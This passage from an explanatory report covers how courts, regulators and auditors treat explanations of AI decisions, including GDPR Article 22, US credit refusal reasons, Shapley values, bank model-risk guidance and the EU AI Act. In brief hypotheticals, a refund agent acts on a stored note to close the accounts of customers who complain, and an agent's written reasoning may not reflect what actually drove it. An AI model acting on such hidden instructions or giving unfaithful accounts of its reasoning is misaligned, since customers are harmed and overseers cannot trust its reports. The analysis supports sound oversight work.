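None of these courts had to rule on a SHAP or LIME analysis, so their tests apply to those methods only by analogy. All but the Wisconsin court gave little weight to secrecy or complexity as an excuse. Where they required an explanation, it had to help the affected person do something, such as correct an error or contest the result.

Suppose a European shop's agent closes a customer's account for suspected abuse of refunds, and a court decides that the effect on the customer is significant enough for Article 22. The record shows that the agent had read a list of four refunds from the past year. The shop could send the customer any of the following:

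| What the shop sends | Can the customer follow it? | Does it give the reasons actually applied? |
|---|---|---|
| The full trajectory | Probably not | It shows what the agent read and did, but not what mattered |
| Shapley values for 40 components | Probably not | Only in part, even if they are exact |
| The agent's written reasoning | Yes | Unknown without a test |
| "With three refunds instead of four, the agent would have left your account open." | Yes | Yes, as far as it goes, if reruns of the acting model support it |

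The last option is closest to what the CJEU suggested in CK's case. It also gives the customer something to check. If one of the four refunds belonged to someone else with the same name, the customer could point this out and ask for a new decision.

Attribution could help the shop find that counterfactual sentence. If the list of refunds had a high score, the shop could change the list and run the agent again. The scores alone would not meet the CJEU's standard, for much the same reason that a formula would not. The counterfactual sentence might not be enough either. If the agent had a stored note with an instruction to close the accounts of customers who complain, that note would be part of the "procedure and principles actually applied", and an explanation that covered only the refunds would omit what the customer most needed to know.

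## What do regulators and auditors accept as an explanation?

Regulators set requirements for explanations in advance, while courts decide what counts as an explanation once a dispute has begun. Under one of the most specific requirements, in place since the 1970s, US lenders must give the main reasons when they refuse someone credit. Some lenders now calculate those reasons with Shapley values.

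### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses credit, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant about the right to receive them. It can't simply cite its internal standards or tell the applicant they failed to reach a qualifying score, according to the wording quoted in *Reg B Adverse Action*, a discussion on a forum for bank compliance staff.

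The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, states in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the lender used a scoring system to make the decision, it may cite only factors in that system and may not leave out a principal one. It must give the true reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant won't see how it relates to creditworthiness. The CFPB doesn't require a specific number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help.

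This requires the explanation to be faithful, much like the CJEU's phrase "actually applied". But a lender can satisfy it with very little information, because it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short.

The CFPB stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give the specific reasons for a refusal even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. It withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The regulation and its commentary remain, and neither makes an exception for complex algorithms, so lenders that use them must still give specific reasons.

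### Two comparisons, two reasons

A refused applicant usually has several weak points, and the lender needs a way to decide which were the principal reasons for the refusal. The commentary describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average and picks the factors where the applicant fell furthest below it. One method uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

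The choice can change the stated reason. In this invented example, a lender adds up points for three factors, and an applicant needs at least 150 points to pass.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 59 | −1 | 88 | 28 |
| Level of debt | 40 | 58 | 18 | 48 | 8 |
| Length of residence | 30 | 34 | 4 | 42 | 12 |
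| Total | 130 | 151 | 21 | 178 | 48 |

Compared with people who barely passed, this applicant's main problem is debt, and their payment history is slightly better than that group's average. Compared with all applicants, the main problem is payment history, and debt matters least. The results can differ because people with a weak payment history usually pass only if they have little debt.

Both reasons are true. The applicant needs 20 more points and could get them by improving either factor. But one letter would encourage them to pay off debts, and the other to pay bills on time. The ban on leaving out a principal reason doesn't resolve the conflict, since the method determines which reasons are principal.

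Bordt and colleagues warned that a company could shape an explanation through its choice of reference data. The regulator has approved two choices, which does limit this, but a lender can still calculate the explanation both ways and adopt the one it prefers.

### From scorecards to Shapley values

For a formula that adds up points, both approved methods already give Shapley values. A factor contributes the same number of points whichever factors come before it, so averaging over all orders changes nothing. If f_i is the formula for the points from factor i, its Shapley value is

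φ_i = f_i(applicant) − average of f_i in the comparison group

This is the shortfall with its sign reversed. Compared with all applicants, payment history gets 60 − 88 = −28, and the three values add up to −48, which is the whole gap between the applicant and the average.

Many newer credit models combine hundreds of decision trees, in which the effect of debt may depend on income. A factor then has no fixed number of points, so the lender cannot calculate the averages that the commentary describes. The lender can use Shapley values instead. It chooses a comparison group and assigns each model input a share of the gap between the applicant's score and the group's average. It then ranks the inputs that lowered the score and translates the top few into phrases such as "level of debt".

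Two of these steps can cause legal problems. A model may have a dozen inputs that measure debt, and the lender has to decide whether to merge them before ranking. That decision can change which reason comes first, as with the two lines about the late parcel. The lender must also decide how to replace an absent input. The conditional option can assign importance to an input that the model ignores. A lender that cited such an input would break the rule against naming factors that the system didn't score, which is another argument for the marginal option.

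The commentary accepts other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of either approved method. A lender can't apply either approved method to a model that doesn't add up points, so it is unclear what the lender should compare that model's Shapley values with. Still, Shapley values suit this duty better than they suit the questions about the refund, because a notice only has to name the main factors. Shapley values can't show that changing a factor would have changed the decision, but a notice doesn't have to say that.

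### What bank supervisors ask of a model

A refusal notice explains one decision, but bank supervisors mainly want to know whether the bank has good reason to rely on the model at all. In April 2026, three US agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on this subject. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes validation, which usually happens before a bank first uses a model. Validators examine the model's design and assumptions, compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep checking as conditions change. For a credit model, they might compare predicted defaults with actual ones.

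The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough influence to get the model changed. Documentation supports this by recording recommendations, responses and exceptions. If a vendor keeps its code secret, the bank should still try to understand the model's design and monitor its results.

Attribution plays a small part in this. The agencies accept that evaluating a model's theory may be impractical, and they mention "interpretability measures" and comparison with other models as alternatives. A validator might use SHAP to look for factors that affect the score in an implausible direction. Since Bilodeau and colleagues found SHAP close to guessing about the direction of an effect, the validator should then check the result by changing the factor and rerunning the model.

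A footnote in this guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", although regulators still expect banks to choose suitable controls for them. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. Its *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew older guidance at the same time, including a 1997 document on examining credit scoring models, and announced a planned request for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

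Supervisors kept asking about AI in the meantime. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that they had begun to raise it in routine examinations. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reported that in September the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for its examiners.

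The OCC's *Super Intelligence*, issued on 4 November 2026, deals with agents directly. Following an executive order, the OCC now calls AI "super intelligence", so the document covers ordinary AI systems. It assesses an agent's risk by what the agent could do rather than by how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can start payments may need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

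A bank could consider several factors when it rates an agent's risk, including explainability, whether the agent's actions are reversible, and what it has permission to do, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Before deployment, a bank may also document what an agent is for, which systems it can use, and when a person must review its work. An auditor could use this document to decide whether an action was permitted. The framework creates no new obligations for banks, so it shows what examiners may ask about but not what answers they will accept.

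Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) covers all models in a single guideline, *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. Its definition of a model includes AI methods that process input data to generate results, which seems broad enough to cover an agent's language model. When institutions asked for more guidance on explainability, OSFI added it for several stages of a model's life, but each institution still sets its own requirements, which can depend on a model's purpose, its autonomy and its effect on customers. Institutions should consider alternative controls for autonomous or "black box" models, and someone independent of the developers must review each model.

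International bodies have taken a similar position. In *Managing Explanations* (2025), Pérez-Cruz and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements warned that post-hoc methods such as SHAP and LIME can be inaccurate and unstable. They suggested that supervisors could accept less explainable models if the performance gain justifies it and other safeguards limit the risk. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, released a similar proposal for consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It recommends more explainable AI where appropriate and feasible, or else compensating controls. The FSB's practices cover agents but aren't binding.

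Compensating controls can make an agent safer without explaining its decisions. If the shop had capped refunds at $50, the agent could not have issued the $80 refund, whatever it had read. Such a cap is sensible, but it would not help an investigator explain why the agent tried to issue the refund.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its main duties on high-risk systems, which include those used to assess people's creditworthiness or to select job applicants. A shop's refund agent would normally fall outside this group. Four articles affect what an auditor or an affected person can learn:

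| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider (the developer) | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life |
| 13 | Provider | Deployers must be able to interpret the system's output and use it properly, with instructions that describe its limits |
| 26 | Deployer (the organisation using it) | Human oversight, monitoring, and keeping the logs it controls for at least six months |
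| 86 | Deployer | An explanation for people whom a decision seriously affects |

Article 13 of the EU AI Act mentions technical features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable", and it doesn't name a method. A provider could offer attribution scores as such a feature, but would still have to tell deployers how accurate the system is and how to collect and interpret its logs.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also applies when a human made the final decision using the system's output. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation,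 so someone in CK's position might still rely on the GDPR.

The wording of Article 86 suggests that an explanation should describe the whole procedure rather than list scores. If a bank's agent recommended refusing a loan and an employee agreed, the bank would have to explain both what the agent contributed and why the loan was refused.

Amendments in 2026 postponed the duties in Articles 12, 13 and 26 for systems of this kind from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to systems classed as high-risk, so it will probably have little effect before then.

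Logs that meet Article 12 may still not explain a particular decision. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026) warns of documentation that leaves "the single-case question" unanswered. It proposes that organisations practise by picking one real outcome and reconstructing it within a short time. They would have to show what the system received and produced, who reviewed it, what changed afterwards, and which version was in use. This is a good test of whether the records are complete, but it doesn't show what influenced the agent.

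### What auditors do

The US auditing standard AS 1105 limits how much weight financial auditors can give to a company's own explanation. Auditors can question the company's staff, but the answers alone are not sufficient evidence that a control works. The standard lists other ways to gather evidence, including inspecting documents, asking outsiders for confirmation, recalculating figures, and repeating a procedure independently.

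These distinctions apply well to agents. Asking an agent why it paid the refund resembles questioning staff, and rerunning the agent without the note resembles repeating a procedure. Checking the refund against the payment company's ledger is outside confirmation. Attribution scores resemble an analyst's estimate, which can help an auditor decide where to look but needs other evidence to support it.

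Published audits of algorithms rarely depend on explanations of individual decisions. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies and found that six did not meet its basic requirements. It checked, among other things, who was responsible for each algorithm, how the body tested it for bias, and who could access it. Similarly, under the Federal Reserve's guidance, a bank's internal auditors generally evaluate whether the bank manages its models properly and don't repeat the validators' work.

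Another common kind of audit tests outcomes across many cases. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. An auditor can calculate this without access to the model or any theory of how it works.

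A test that compares selection rates can reveal a pattern that no single case would show, but it can't explain an individual rejection. A woman the tool rejected might also have been rejected if she were a man, and a tool that selects men and women at equal rates might still have rejected someone because of their sex.

The same limit applies to the refund agent. Suppose an auditor checks 400 randomly chosen refunds and finds 12 that broke the policy. The estimated breach rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 5.2%. That estimate can help a shop decide whether to keep the agent, but it doesn't show whether the $80 refund was a breach or why the agent paid it. Outcome tests are also weak evidence about rare events. An auditor who found no breaches in 300 cases could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 1%, and a 1% rate may be too high if a breach means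 emptying someone's account.

Auditors therefore tend to judge a system by testing its outcomes and checking its controls, and to judge a case from records. Guidance from data protection authorities allows both. *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020), by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, distinguishes explanations of how an organisation governs its system from those of a particular result. It treats methods like SHAP and LIME as supplements whose limits the organisation must understand. In a January 2026 report on agents, the Information Commissioner's Office emphasised that organisations remain responsible for how their agents use personal data.

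Industry guidance has also begun to call for explanations of agents' individual decisions. In *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, FINOS, a foundation that develops open-source software for finance, asks for records of all agents' actions, reasoning and "decision factors". Actions are easy to record, as is the reasoning if the provider reveals it, but decision factors are harder. A bank that copies them from the agent's written reasoning records only the model's own account of what influenced its decision.

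### Why the credit method doesn't transfer to agents

Most components of an agent's trajectory can't be treated as factors under the credit rules, because the approved methods need an average for every factor and these components don't have one. A lender can calculate the average number of points for debt, but there is no average letter from an applicant or average result of a database search that the agent ran for only one person.

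An auditor can delete the letter instead, but this compares the applicant with someone who sent no letter, not with other applicants. Substituting another applicant's letter changes the job, the family and the writing style, so the score would reflect all of these changes at once.

A fixed list also gives each factor a definite meaning, whereas a passage of text can contain several possible reasons. Suppose an applicant writes in a letter that she missed two payments while on maternity leave, and the letter strongly influenced the agent's refusal. The agent may have reacted to the missed payments, which a lender may consider, or to the maternity leave, which could make the refusal unlawful sex discrimination. Scoring single words wouldn't settle this, because the meaning depends on how they combine. A better test is to rerun the agent with a letter that blames the same missed payments on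 a broken leg.

When an agent refuses a loan after several stages, the lender also needs a record of which stages led to the refusal, or it can't give the right reasons. The CFPB's commentary covers lenders that combine a scoring system with a person's judgement. If the applicant failed at one stage, the reasons must come from that stage. If the score was borderline and a person then refused the application, the reasons must come from both stages. An agent might similarly get a borderline score from a tool and then refuse the loan after reading the applicant's bank statements. It is unclear which rules would apply to that second stage, since the commentary describes judgement as something a person exercises.

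Explaining the tool's score would not be enough. Under the commentary, a lender that lists the factors behind an applicant's credit score has not explained why it refused the loan. Likewise, explaining a tool's result doesn't explain what the agent did with it.

A lender could avoid much of this by having the agent read the documents and fill in a fixed form, then using an ordinary scoring formula to make the decision. The lender could then calculate its reasons by an approved method, and an auditor could check each entry on the form against the documents. This would fit the FSB's preference for more explainable AI where it is feasible. It works less well if the agent also chooses which documents to request, because the formula can't score a fact that the agent never looked for.
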